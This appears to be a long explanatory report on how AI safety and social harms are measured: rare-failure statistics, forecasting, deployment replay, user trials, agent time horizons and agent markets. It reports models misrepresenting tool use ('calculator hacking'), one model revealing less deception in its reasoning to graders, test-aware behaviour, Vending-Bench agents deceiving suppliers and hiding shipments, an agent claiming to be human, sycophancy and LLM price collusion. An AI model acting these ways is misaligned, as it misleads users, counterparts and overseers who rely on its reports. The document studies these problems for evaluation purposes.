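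| Tests without a failure | Highest rate still compatible, at 95% confidence | Failures this would allow per day |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3 in 1,000 | 3,000,000 |
| 10,000 | 3 in 10,000 | 300,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 3 in 1,000,000 | 3,000 |
| 3,000,000,000 | 1 in 1,000,000,000 | 1 |

So even after 10,000 tests without a failure, a model could still fail 300,000 times a day. At that rate, a person who had ten conversations a day would encounter the failure about once a year. That would be acceptable for a clumsy translation, but not for encouragement to commit suicide.

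The limit is also optimistic for real tests because the rule assumes that the test conversations resemble real ones and that the grader catches every failure. If it catches only half of them, the limit doubles to 6/*n*. The most doubtful assumption is that the conversations are independent, because testers often run the same prompt several times or generate thousands of prompts from a few templates.

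### Right once and right every time

Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues at Google (2026) show in *Humanity's First Exam* how much repetition can matter. Their benchmark has 544 questions that are easy for most people, such as counting the mugs in a picture that aren't steaming. The questions come in 136 groups of four, each with one original question and three variants that change details but keep the task equally hard. The researchers put every question to 18 models six times.

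The five best models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try and got at least one answer right in every group of four versions. But when they had to answer all four versions correctly four times each, 16 answers in all, their average fell to 86%. Small differences between models also grew. Claude Opus 5.5 was 6.6 percentage points behind OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra on single tries and 29.4 points behind on the stricter measure.

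If a model failed 3% of the time, independently on each try, it would get 16 out of 16 about 61% of the time. The real figure is higher because failures cluster on particular questions. Across the 18 models, roughly half of the shortfall came from questions that a model got wrong on all six attempts. A tiny detail could make a question difficult. In one group about spatial reasoning, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant. Models answered that variant wrongly in 78 of 108 attempts, compared with 11 of 324 for the other three variants combined. A tester who tried one of those three would have formed a good impression of the model, and repeating that question a hundred times would have changed little.

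These percentages do not estimate how often models fail in ordinary use, because Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one model had already got wrong and gave the models no tools. Individual people answered 91% of the original questions correctly, which is below the best models' score on single tries. The benchmark is most useful as a warning about headline scores. An office that wants to automate a task completely needs to know whether the model will get it right every time, and it can't learn that from a score of 97%.

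### Extrapolating from near misses

Running billions of tests is impractical, so researchers have looked for ways to learn more from each one. An ordinary safety test tries each prompt once, so a prompt that would produce a harmful answer once in 200 tries usually passes, as does one that never would. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), by Jones, Tong and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, uses such differences in probability to predict failures that have not happened yet.

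The researchers first choose a behaviour, such as giving instructions for making chlorine gas, and collect many prompts that might elicit it. For each prompt, they estimate an elicitation probability, which is the chance that one answer will show the behaviour. They can estimate this directly by sampling hundreds of answers and counting the bad ones. Most of their experiments instead use the probability that the model assigns to one particular harmful sentence, which takes less computation.

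Next they keep only the ten prompts with the highest probabilities, since ordinary prompts reveal little about the most dangerous ones. They convert each probability *p* into a score, −ln(−ln *p*), and compare it with the share of prompts that score at least as high. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maximums, suggests that for many kinds of data the logarithm of this share falls roughly in a straight line as the score rises. So they fit a line:

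ln(share of prompts with at least this score) = *a* × score + *b*

To predict the probability for the worst of *N* prompts, they set the share to 1/*N*. This gives a score of −(ln *N* + *b*)/*a*, which they convert back into a probability.

Suppose a developer tests 1,000 prompts. The top 1% have an elicitation probability of at least 1 in 10,000 (10^−4), and the top 0.1% have one of at least 1 in 1,000 (10^−3). The exponent has shrunk by a quarter, from 4 to 3. A straight line in the scores means that it shrinks by a quarter again with every tenfold increase in prompts, to 2.25 for the worst of 10,000 prompts and about 1.69 for the worst of 100,000. The worst of 100,000 prompts should therefore produce the harmful answer about one time in 50, even though the developer may not have seen any harmful answers in testing.

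A developer can also use the forecast to estimate the chance of at least one bad answer across all *N* prompts. This chance can be high even when no single prompt is very likely to produce one, because many small chances add up.

To check the method, Jones and colleagues generated 100,000 prompts for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, then compared forecasts made from small samples with the results for the rest. When they used 900 prompts to predict the worst of 90,000, their forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true probability 86% of the time. Across all settings, including samples as small as 100, this fell to 72%. The average error on a logarithmic scale was equivalent to a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have been very far off. A simpler statistical model that used all the prompts did worse. It also underestimated the danger, which is the more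 worrying mistake before a release, 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the new method.

In a smaller experiment, they also sampled full answers and checked them for useful instructions, which is closer to what a developer wants to know. In 75% of cases, the forecasts were right about whether at least one prompt would succeed more than half the time. In another experiment, Claude 3.5 Sonnet received up to 90,000 different system prompts and had to choose between two actions, one of which was power-seeking or self-preserving. The predicted worst-case probabilities were off by an average of five percentage points.

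A forecast that is off by a factor of ten is still useful to a developer that has found nothing in 1,000 tests and would otherwise have only the rule of three. It could help show whether the worst prompt is likely to work one time in 50 or one time in 50 million. The main weakness is how far the method has to extrapolate. Going from 1,000 tests to a billion conversations means covering six orders of magnitude, and the experiments never went beyond three. Jones and colleagues think the method could extend that far, but ten data points are a thin basis for it, especially if the most dangerous prompts belong to an unusual type that the sample lacks.

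### Replaying real conversations

The forecasts of Jones and colleagues depend on test prompts that resemble real use. OpenAI can get these from its users' past conversations. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) replayed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026 with newer models. The users had allowed OpenAI to use their data to improve its models, and the researchers removed identifying information first.

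The researchers pick a user message at random, keep the conversation up to that point, delete the old model's reply and have the unreleased model write a new one. An automated audit searches the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody had listed. Another model then grades the replies for known kinds, and the share of bad replies is their forecast. After the release, the researchers grade real conversations in the same way to check the forecast.

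OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports forecasts of how often GPT-5.4 would show 20 kinds of misbehaviour, including disallowed sexual content and lying about tool use. The researchers fixed these forecasts before looking at the results used to score them, although they included a change made to the software after GPT-5.4's release. They also made forecasts after the fact for earlier models in the GPT-5 series. The typical forecast was off by a factor of 1.5. For a true rate of 10 in 100,000, that means a forecast of about 7 or 15 in 100,000.

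The method was good at predicting whether a problem would get better or worse. For kinds of disallowed content whose rate changed by at least a factor of 1.5, it predicted the direction correctly 92% of the time. OpenAI's usual tests, which use deliberately difficult prompts, did so 54% of the time, barely better than chance.

For GPT-5.4, the researchers also tried a simpler rival method, which did much better. It assumed that every rate would stay the same as with the previous model. Replay beat this assumption for only 11 of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour, and its overall score was no better. Replay's advantage appeared where rates changed substantially, in 8 cases out of 11. Those cases matter most for a release decision, but a developer does not know beforehand which they will be.

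The worst error concerned "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched for something. The forecast for GPT-5.4 was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the true rate was 35.2, or 21 times as high. Detecting calculator hacking was also the method's main success. The behaviour first appeared with GPT-5.1, and the researchers later found it by auditing replayed conversations with that model, so the audit could have discovered it before release.

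Williams and colleagues traced most of the large errors to differences between the software they used for replay and the software that runs ChatGPT. They estimate that with a perfect copy of ChatGPT's software, the largest error for GPT-5.4 would have been a factor of about 2.5. If they are right, better engineering can remove much of the error.

Replay also reduces evaluation awareness. When the researchers asked GPT-5.2 to tell tests from real use, it classified about 5% of real conversations and about 5% of replayed ones as tests, compared with nearly 100% of the traditional tests. Replay should therefore make it harder for bad behaviour to go undetected in a model that behaves well only when it recognises a test.

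OpenAI now uses such estimates in its release process. The GPT-5.5 card, for example, includes estimates of disallowed content on a representative sample of user traffic. Before releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI replayed more than 54,000 coding tasks from its own staff, and Astra received about half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. Replaying work by agents is harder because the new model may edit files or send messages. The researchers have another model imitate the responses of the tools the agent uses, so the unreleased model cannot do real damage.

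People outside OpenAI can do something similar with WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024. Forecasts based on 100,000 of these conversations were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for forecasts based on recent private data. When two models were compared, the WildChat forecasts were right about which would behave better in 64% of cases. GPT-5.1 also showed calculator hacking when tested on the old conversations. Outside researchers therefore have a way to check a company's claims, though a rather weak one.

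### What the forecasts take for granted

Replay cannot reliably detect very rare faults. OpenAI does not expect it to measure anything that happens in fewer than 1 in 200,000 messages. A fault that occurs once in ten million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of a million. The method of Jones and colleagues can forecast rarer behaviours, but somebody has to define each behaviour first, so a forecast of how often a model gives instructions for making chlorine gas would not reveal a problem with flattery.

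The audit in the replay method is meant to reduce this dependence. Calculator hacking is an encouraging example, but it is only one example, and the fault was fairly common. In April 2025, replay would have produced thousands of flattering replies. OpenAI's response would have depended on whether the auditor regarded flattery as a fault, and flattery had counted as an improvement in the company's own A/B test.

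Graders can also become worse at detecting known faults. To detect deception, OpenAI's graders often rely on the reasoning a model writes before it answers. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra was less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to include incriminating information in this reasoning. If this continues, a fall in detected deception could mean either that models deceive less often or that their written reasoning reveals less of it.

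Both methods also assume that people will use the new model much as they used the old one. But attackers adapt to the defences they meet, and ordinary users' habits change too. In its account of the GPT-4o update, OpenAI wrote that people had begun to use ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which it had not seen as much even a year earlier. Conversations from early 2024 would have contained too little of this to show how the updated model would handle it. Williams and colleagues found that rates of misbehaviour often varied more from week to week within a single model's use than between one model and the next, though changes to system prompts may explain part of this.

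Replay has another limit that more data would not remove. It usually generates only one new reply to a conversation that a person had with an older model. Researchers can see that the new model flatters this person, but not how the person responds, whether they return the next evening, or what they decide to do after three months of being told they are right.

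## Trials that follow chatbot users for weeks or months

Since 2025, several teams have run randomised trials to learn how people respond to chatbots over time. The trials assign people by chance to different chatbots or to different ways of using one. This makes the groups similar at the start, so a later difference between them probably comes from the chatbot. Cause and effect are much harder to separate in studies that only observe what people choose to do.

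Researchers often report a standardised effect, which is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation (SD), a measure of how much individuals vary. An effect of 0.1 SD is small. If a chatbot made its users 0.1 SD lonelier, a randomly chosen user would be lonelier than a randomly chosen non-user about 53% of the time, compared with 50% if it had no effect.

### Nine ways of using ChatGPT

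In a four-week trial published in 2025, OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab asked 981 people to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. They assigned each person to one of nine groups, which combined a mode (text, neutral voice or expressive voice) with a type of conversation (personal, non-personal or open-ended). The researchers measured loneliness, time spent with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use.

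Personal conversations were associated with slightly more loneliness but less dependence at moderate levels of use. According to OpenAI, non-personal conversations tended to increase emotional dependence, especially with heavy use. People who used ChatGPT for longer each day also fared worse, but OpenAI cautions that this is only a correlation. The researchers had not assigned the length of use, so loneliness may have led people to use ChatGPT more.

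All nine groups used ChatGPT, so the trial could not show whether using it is better or worse than not using it. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026), which appears to draw on the same experiment, reports that emotional support from AI shifted people's preferences even when they had not chosen it.

### Making a chatbot warmer or colder

Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) varied the chatbot itself in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*. Several of them work at the UK AI Security Institute. They used a steering vector, a set of numbers added to a model's internal calculations, to make the model seek a relationship with the user, for instance by showing emotion or talking about itself. Subtracting the vector made the model cold and formal. They applied the vector to Llama-3.1-70B, an open model much smaller than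 the leading ones, at five strengths from −1 to +1.

In the main trial, 2,028 British adults talked to one of these versions for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. Another 1,506 people had a single conversation and answered questions a month later.

In the first session, people rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth session, the difference had fallen to 4 points, but attachment had grown. People felt about 6 points sadder on average when conversations with a warm version ended, and this sadness increased over the month. They also became more interested in future AI companionship, an effect Kirk and colleagues did not detect after a single conversation. A one-session test would therefore have overestimated the lasting appeal of warmth and missed much of the attachment.

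About 23% of participants came to want the chatbot more while liking it less, which the researchers treat as a possible sign of dependence. They estimate that one extra person showed this pattern for every 23 who used a warm version of the chatbot instead of a cold one. For people who also had emotional conversations, the estimate was one for every 11. These results come from survey answers, and nobody diagnosed the participants with an addiction.

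Warmth had no detectable effect on emotional health (0.00 SD, 95% confidence interval −0.05 to 0.05). This rules out all but very small effects over four weeks, but not larger ones over a year. Discussing emotional topics left people 0.06 SD worse off than discussing politics did.

### Three weeks of flattery

OpenAI withdrew its sycophantic GPT-4o update within days, so the incident provided little evidence about prolonged flattery. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment that studied it over three weeks. The researchers instructed an older version of GPT-4o to be flattering, neutral or challenging, and assigned 1,364 American adults to one of these three versions or to a group without AI. They asked participants with a chatbot to have 12 conversations about personal matters during the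 three weeks.

People in the flattery group were less satisfied with their real social interactions than people in the neutral group, scoring 5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale, a difference of 0.20 SD. The flattery group still preferred to ask friends and family for advice, but by a smaller margin. They did not spend less time with other people or become less intellectually humble. The study used topics where flattery could do harm, such as neglecting sleep or ending a friendship, so ordinary use might produce smaller effects.

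In a separate experiment, 500 people tried all three versions, and 54.6% preferred to continue with the flattering one. Letting users choose a personality is therefore unlikely to solve the problem.

### Two weeks without AI

In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) assigned 625 American ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either 14 days or one day. A browser extension blocked 36 services.

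Loneliness fell by 0.10 SD more in the 14-day group. The difference was 0.16 SD among the 442 people who answered a survey two weeks after the trial. The 14-day group also met more people in person, though their general wellbeing did not change. About 84% of participants had used ChatGPT mostly for productivity, so AI companionship alone can't explain the loneliness result. Some said they had asked friends, relatives or colleagues for help they would otherwise have sought from AI.

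The result is interesting but tentative. Participants knew which group they were in, and all had been willing to give up AI for $40 a week, which probably excluded some of the people most attached to it. By the final survey, 26% of the one-day group had dropped out, compared with 14% of the 14-day group, who could earn a much larger bonus. Zhao and colleagues adjusted for the uneven dropout and got similar results, but no adjustment can fully recover the missing answers.

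The researchers had also planned the trial to detect an effect of 0.3 SD, three times the size of the one they found. A simple comparison of two groups of 250, roughly the number who finished, would detect an effect of 0.1 SD only about one time in five. Repeated surveys improved those odds. Even so, when a study has a low chance of detecting an effect, the estimates that reach statistical significance tend to be too large.

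### Longer studies without random assignment

Studies that only observe people can run longer. The psychologists Dunigan Folk and Elizabeth Dunn surveyed more than 2,000 people every quarter for a year. They found that higher chatbot use was associated with more loneliness, according to the news site 404 Media. *Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) followed users of social chatbots over time and found that sustained companionship predicted lower wellbeing, apparently because users had less contact with other people.

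Unlike a single survey, repeated surveys can show whether chatbot use rose before loneliness did. They still can't rule out a third factor that caused both, such as a divorce. The randomised trials give some support to the idea that AI can displace human contact, but none confirms the size of these correlations.

### Doctors who work with AI

Skills can also change slowly. In the clinical study that Bengio, Clare and colleagues cite, Budzyń and colleagues (2025) measured the adenoma detection rate of 19 experienced endoscopists in Poland before and after their clinics introduced AI that highlights possible growths. Endoscopists are doctors who examine the bowel with a camera, and the adenoma detection rate is the share of examinations in which they find at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous.

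In examinations without AI, the rate fell by about a fifth, from 28.4% in the three months before AI was introduced to 22.4% in the three months after. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, notes that seasonal variation, a different mix of patients or some other trend could explain part of the fall, because the study did not randomly assign doctors or patients.

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) found no clear loss of skill after endoscopists in Norway stopped using AI. Thirteen endoscopists performed 5,013 examinations, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The six experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm in 28.3% of examinations before AI and 27.2% after its removal.

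Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the effect in Poland may be temporary, because the Polish doctors were still using AI in other examinations when their unassisted work got worse. That is plausible, but the Norwegian study also doesn't rule out a fall nearly as large as the Polish one, because its confidence interval for the rate after AI runs from about 23% to 31%. Its experienced doctors performed just over 1,000 examinations in each phase. By the usual formula, reliably detecting a change from 30% to 35% takes about 1,380 per phase.

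### Weakened judgement in Claude conversations

Companies can study far larger samples using their own records. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used software to classify 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude without exposing the raw text to researchers. They looked for conversations that could distort a user's beliefs, or in which the user handed over moral judgements or personal decisions to the AI. In one pattern, users asked Claude for the exact wording of romantic messages, over 50 to 100 exchanges or more, and seemed to send them almost unchanged.

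Of the severe problems, potential to distort beliefs was the most common, and it appeared in fewer than one in 1,000 conversations. About one in 300 showed signs that the user was severely vulnerable. In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, the share with moderate or severe potential for harm rose between late 2024 and late 2025. The cause is unclear, since the kind of people who leave ratings may have changed. Users also gave these potentially harmful conversations more thumbs-up ratings than usual, the same problem OpenAI had with its GPT-4o update.

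The study by Sharma and colleagues can find patterns that a trial of 1,000 people would miss, but it mainly measures the potential for harm. The researchers found some users who later regretted messages that Claude had drafted, but they could usually see only one conversation at a time, not what the person did next or would have done without Claude. Following the same people for six months, with their consent, would help show what they did next. Estimating what they would have done without Claude requires a comparison group.

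### How many people a trial needs

Suppose a trial has two equal groups. Its designers accept a 5% risk of a false alarm and want an 80% chance of detecting a real effect, which statisticians call 80% power. These choices correspond to the values 1.96 and 0.84 on the normal curve. For a standardised effect *d*, the number of people needed in each group is

*n* = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / *d*² ≈ 15.7 / *d*²

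For *d* = 0.1, this formula gives about 1,570 people per group. Halving the effect size quadruples that number. For a harm that either happens to a person or doesn't, a similar formula uses the rate of harm in each group.

| What the trial should detect | People per group |
|---|---|
| Effect of 0.3 SD | 174 |
| Effect of 0.2 SD | 392 |
| Effect of 0.1 SD | 1,570 |
| Effect of 0.05 SD | 6,280 |
| A harm that rises from 1 to 2 in 1,000 people | about 23,500 |
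| A harm that rises from 1 to 2 in 10,000 people | about 235,000 |

If a fifth of participants drop out, a trial needs almost 4,000 people in total to detect an effect of 0.1 SD. Researchers can reduce this number by measuring everyone beforehand and subtracting much of the variation that existed at the start. If scores before and after the trial have a correlation of 0.7, the number needed falls by about half.

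An effect of 0.1 standard deviations (SD) can matter a great deal when many people use a product. Suppose loneliness follows a normal curve, and severe loneliness means a score more than 2 SD above the original average. A chatbot that made everyone lonelier by 0.1 SD would then raise the share of severely lonely people from 2.3% to 2.9%. Among 500 million users, that is about three million more people.

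Rare harms are a bigger obstacle. If the rate of a harm doubled from 1 to 2 in 10,000, it would affect an extra 50,000 of those 500 million users, but no trial described here is nearly large enough to detect that change. Researchers could limit recruitment to vulnerable people, among whom the harm should be more common, but they would then be exposing those most at risk to a product they suspect is harmful.

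### Whether a trial fits before a release

US proposals for testing before release allow 21 to 30 days. A four-week trial takes 28 days, not counting the time needed to recruit participants and analyse their answers. It fits into 30 days only if the researchers have already recruited volunteers and planned their analysis.

Existing trials have been much slower than that. Zhao and colleagues enrolled their first participants in May 2026 and published in November, while Anthropic went from Mythos 5 to Mythos 5.2 between June and November. Ibrahim and colleagues began their experiments in January 2026 with a version of GPT-4o from November 2024. The Norwegian endoscopy trial ran from 2021 to 2025.

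Money is a smaller problem. A leading developer can easily afford a trial with 4,000 participants, which would cost roughly $260,000 at the rates that Zhao and colleagues paid, plus staff and software. A trial also doesn't always have to delay the release. METR examined a snapshot of Mythos 5.2 nearly seven weeks before the model's release, so a four-week trial of that snapshot could have run alongside the other tests. To run it, Anthropic would have had to give thousands of outsiders access to an unreleased model and accept that the final version might behave differently.

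Requiring a four-week trial of companion chatbots or other products meant for daily personal use therefore seems feasible. Such a trial could detect moderate changes in attachment or loneliness, but not a loss of skill that takes a year to develop. A trial that takes AI away from its users is impossible before release because the product has no established users yet.

Developers can run much larger trials once release begins. They already run A/B tests, and a developer with 500 million users could put 250,000 people in each group for several months, which is enough to detect some of the rare harms in the table. The developer would need participants' consent and would have to ask them about their lives, because it could not tell from usage records alone whether someone had stopped seeing friends.

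### Carrying results over to the next model

Researchers may not need to run a new long trial for every model. If successive versions of a chatbot behave alike, evidence about one applies to the next, and researchers can build up knowledge about each type of product. China already has separate rules for one such type, companion chatbots.

Kirk and colleagues scored 100 models released from 2023 to 2025 on how much they sought a relationship with the user. Scores rose by almost one point a year on a ten-point scale. The median 2025 model matched a steering strength of about 0.28 in their trial, where users' attachment peaked at about 0.5 and was lower at full strength. A developer could score a new model on the same test prompts to find its equivalent steering strength. If that had risen from 0.28 towards 0.5, the developer could expect users to become more attached to the model.

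Some results do seem to hold across quite different models. Kirk and colleagues found that a chatbot's warmth had no effect on general wellbeing over four weeks, Ibrahim and colleagues found no effect from flattery over three weeks, and Zhao and colleagues found none from giving up AI for two. Kirk and colleagues also found that giving the chatbot a memory of past conversations made little difference to most outcomes, so not every new feature needs a new trial.

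Other results conflict. In the trial by OpenAI and MIT, non-personal conversations tended to increase emotional dependence. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, emotional conversations increased reliance by almost 9 points on a 100-point scale compared with political ones. The trials used different measures and different models, and it is hard to tell which difference explains the disagreement.

Results also depend on a product's purpose. 404 Media describes a two-week trial in which texting with a random human peer reduced new college students' loneliness, while texting with a chatbot had no significant effect. But *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026) reports that students who used Flourish, an app designed to improve wellbeing, scored 0.33 SD higher on positive emotions after six weeks than a control group, and their loneliness fell more steeply. Flourish encourages people to take steps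 such as expressing gratitude to someone they know. A general-purpose model can power both kinds of product, so a result for one would be a poor guide to the other.

Users also change. In the trial by Zhao and colleagues, giving up AI reduced loneliness more among people with older ChatGPT accounts. If that holds, the same model could have a larger effect in 2028 than in 2026 because its users will have had longer to form habits around it.

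Evidence from older models is therefore most useful for predicting the direction of an effect when the product and its use stay much the same. A small trial could check whether a new model still fits the pattern. In one experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues, people rated a flattering chatbot 0.54 SD higher on emotional support than a neutral one after a single conversation. By the formula above, detecting a difference of that size takes about 54 people per group, a trial a developer could run in a day. Predicting effects on people's friendships three weeks later from that first conversation would still depend on the older trial, so researchers would have to repeat the long version from time to time.

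## AI agents that run for months and trade with one another

Long tests should be easier to run on AI agents than on people. Agents don't have to be recruited, and they can get through a simulated year in far less than a year. It is less clear how well such a test predicts how agents will behave over months of real work, or whether testing agents one at a time shows how they will affect each other.

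### How long a task an agent can finish

The best-known measure here is the time horizon, which Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) at METR introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that it completes half the time. METR pays skilled professionals to do tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and times them. The model then attempts each task six times, and METR fits a curve to the results, which one can write as

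chance of success = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*k*)

where *t* is the time a person needs, *h* is the horizon and *k* sets how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the chance is one half.

A model with a two-hour time horizon succeeds about half the time on two-hour tasks overall, but its chances can vary widely from task to task. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes for GPT-5. On tasks of roughly that length, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. METR measures task length by timing professionals who are new to each project and so work more slowly than someone who knows the code.

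AI systems' time horizons, meaning the length of the tasks they can finish, have grown quickly. In January 2026, the longest horizon METR had measured was about five hours. By November, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and the horizon was doubling roughly every 3.6 months, according to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), a news report on the update by Kinniment and colleagues.

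METR has had trouble keeping its tests hard enough for the models. To estimate the task length at which a model fails half the time, METR needs tasks that the model fails, but most of its original tasks took people eight hours or less. In January 2026, METR raised the number of tasks longer than eight hours from 14 to 31, which was soon too few. Cotra (2026), who works at METR, reports in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that the estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. By May, METR was warning that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

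Calibrating longer tasks takes a lot of expert time. If three experts each attempted 30 tasks of 40 hours, they would need 3,600 hours in total, about two years of full-time work for one person, and some attempts would fail. The November update includes much longer tasks, but most of the human times for them are estimates.

ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data with the uncertainty in human times included. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a plausible systematic error in the human times could change the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The trend is therefore fairly solid, but a release decision usually depends on the level, which is less certain. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that going from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks is much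 easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

METR's original tasks are also cleaner than most work because a program can check the answers. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). OpenAI and Google have published data on the tasks their own employees give to AI. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, calculates that at an 80% success rate, horizons projected from METR's tests are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. These ratios partly reflect different work, since employees may hand over vaguer or harder jobs than a test designer would write, but customers will also give agents vague jobs once they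 are on sale.

### Small errors over many steps

Suppose an agent gets each step right 99.9% of the time, independently of the other steps, and one wrong step ruins the job. In a 50-step test, it succeeds 95% of the time and looks dependable. Its chance of success falls to about 37% over 1,000 steps (0.999^1,000) and about 1 in 22,000 over 10,000 steps.

An agent's time horizon depends heavily on the choice of a 50% success threshold. If an agent is equally likely to make a fatal mistake in every hour's worth of work, its chance of finishing a task of length *t* is 2^(−*t*/*h*), where *h* is its 50% horizon. With a 50% horizon of 40 hours, it would reach 80% reliability only on tasks of up to about 13 hours, and 99% only on tasks of up to about 35 minutes. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons because measuring them would require many more tasks, and a few broken tasks could distort the result.

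Real agents do better than this arithmetic implies when they notice and repair their mistakes. For example, a coding agent runs its code, sees an error message and tries again. The table shows the chance of finishing with no unrepaired error if one step in 1,000 goes wrong.

| Errors the agent repairs | 100 steps | 1,000 steps | 10,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 37% | 0.005% |
| 9 in 10 | 99% | 90% | 37% |
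| 99 in 100 | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

Repairing nine in ten errors lets an agent complete tasks ten times as long with the same reliability. Even a modest improvement in catching mistakes makes much longer tasks feasible, which may be a large part of why horizons have grown so fast.

Repair works only if the agent can see the error and undo it. A failed software test is visible and harmless, but a payment to the wrong supplier may go unnoticed and be impossible to recover. Errors can also cause further errors. An agent that records a delivery as complete when it isn't will plan the next week around goods it doesn't have, and each later step may be sensible given the false record. In that case the independent-steps calculation is too optimistic, and a short test that starts from a clean record won't reveal the problem.

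### A simulated year and a real shop

Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, built Vending-Bench to look for this kind of breakdown. An agent runs a simulated vending machine by finding suppliers, ordering stock by email, setting prices and paying a daily fee. According to the technology blog dvmblog (2026), some agents in the first version misread delivery schedules or got stuck in loops, and one tried to contact the FBI about the fee. A full memory did not explain these failures. Each decision in the simulation is easy, but an agent that could make any one of them correctly still went badly wrong at some point over thousands of decisions.

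In the second version, the agent starts with $500 and is scored on its bank balance after a simulated year. According to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, this version draws on lessons from real vending machines and adds dishonest suppliers, failed deliveries and customers who want refunds. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra led in September 2026 with an average of $15,515, ahead of GPT-6 Sol at $14,428 and Claude Opus 5 at $11,182. The newer Claude Opus 5.5 made only $9,235. Andon Labs estimates that a good human strategy could earn about $63,000, four times the best model's result, though nobody has actually earned that much.

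Claude Fable 5.2 came twelfth in the ranking in November. The model recognised the test and recalled details from the published paper about it, according to 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), a Chinese news report on Andon Labs' findings. It suspected that a supplier's bankruptcy was a trap and that customers' complaints were exam questions, and it placed orders too small to earn wholesale prices. Evaluation awareness probably made the model run the business worse, and its score is weak evidence of how it would run one it believed was real.

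A buyer who compares models only by profit also won't see how they behaved. All three models that Andon Labs tested in September deceived their suppliers. Opus 5.5 made up price histories and misrepresented terms that suppliers had agreed to, Grok 4.7 adopted a written policy of hiding duplicate shipments, and GPT-6 Sol, which had the highest balance, kept goods it had not paid for.

Project Vend tested the same idea in a real shop. In spring 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs had a version of Claude, called Claudius, run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month, and it lost money. According to Anthropic's account of the project's second phase, employees talked Claudius into selling tungsten cubes well below cost, and at one point it claimed to be a human wearing a blue blazer. Claudius had been trained to be helpful and its customers kept asking for discounts, so none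 of this required a rare fault or a clever attacker.

In the second phase, Anthropic upgraded the model, gave it better tools and added a second agent as chief executive to keep Claudius disciplined. Loss-making weeks largely disappeared. The chief executive cut the number of discounts by about 80%, but it approved requests for lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused them. Both agents ran on Claude, and a supervisor is a weak check on a subordinate with the same inclinations. The customers were friendly, curious Anthropic employees who knew about the experiment, while a real shop also has to deal with theft and mischief.

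### Agents that raise prices together

Interactions between agents make new failures possible. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, a 2025 report by Lewis Hammond and colleagues for the Cooperative AI Foundation, sorts these failures into three categories. In miscoordination, agents want the same outcome but fail to achieve it together. In conflict, their goals differ and they harm each other or bystanders. In collusion, they cooperate in ways that benefit them but harm everyone else.

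The clearest evidence of collusion comes from pricing. In the 2024 paper *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, the economists Sara Fish, Yannai Gonczarowski and Ran Shorrer had two agents based on GPT-4 sell competing products in a simulated market. In each of 300 rounds, both agents chose a price without communicating. Each could see both agents' prices and its own sales from the last 100 rounds, and plans it had written for itself. The researchers told the agents to seek long-run profit and did not mention collusion.

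The researchers used a standard model of demand in which buyers move gradually towards the cheaper product. In its usual form, a unit costs 1 to make, competition leads both sellers to charge about 1.47, and a single owner of both products would charge about 1.92. The agents' prices settled above the competitive level, by an amount that depended on the wording of their instructions. Prices were higher when the instructions included a warning against undermining profitability than when they included a statement that undercutting a competitor usually increases sales, and either sentence could appear in an ordinary company's prompt.

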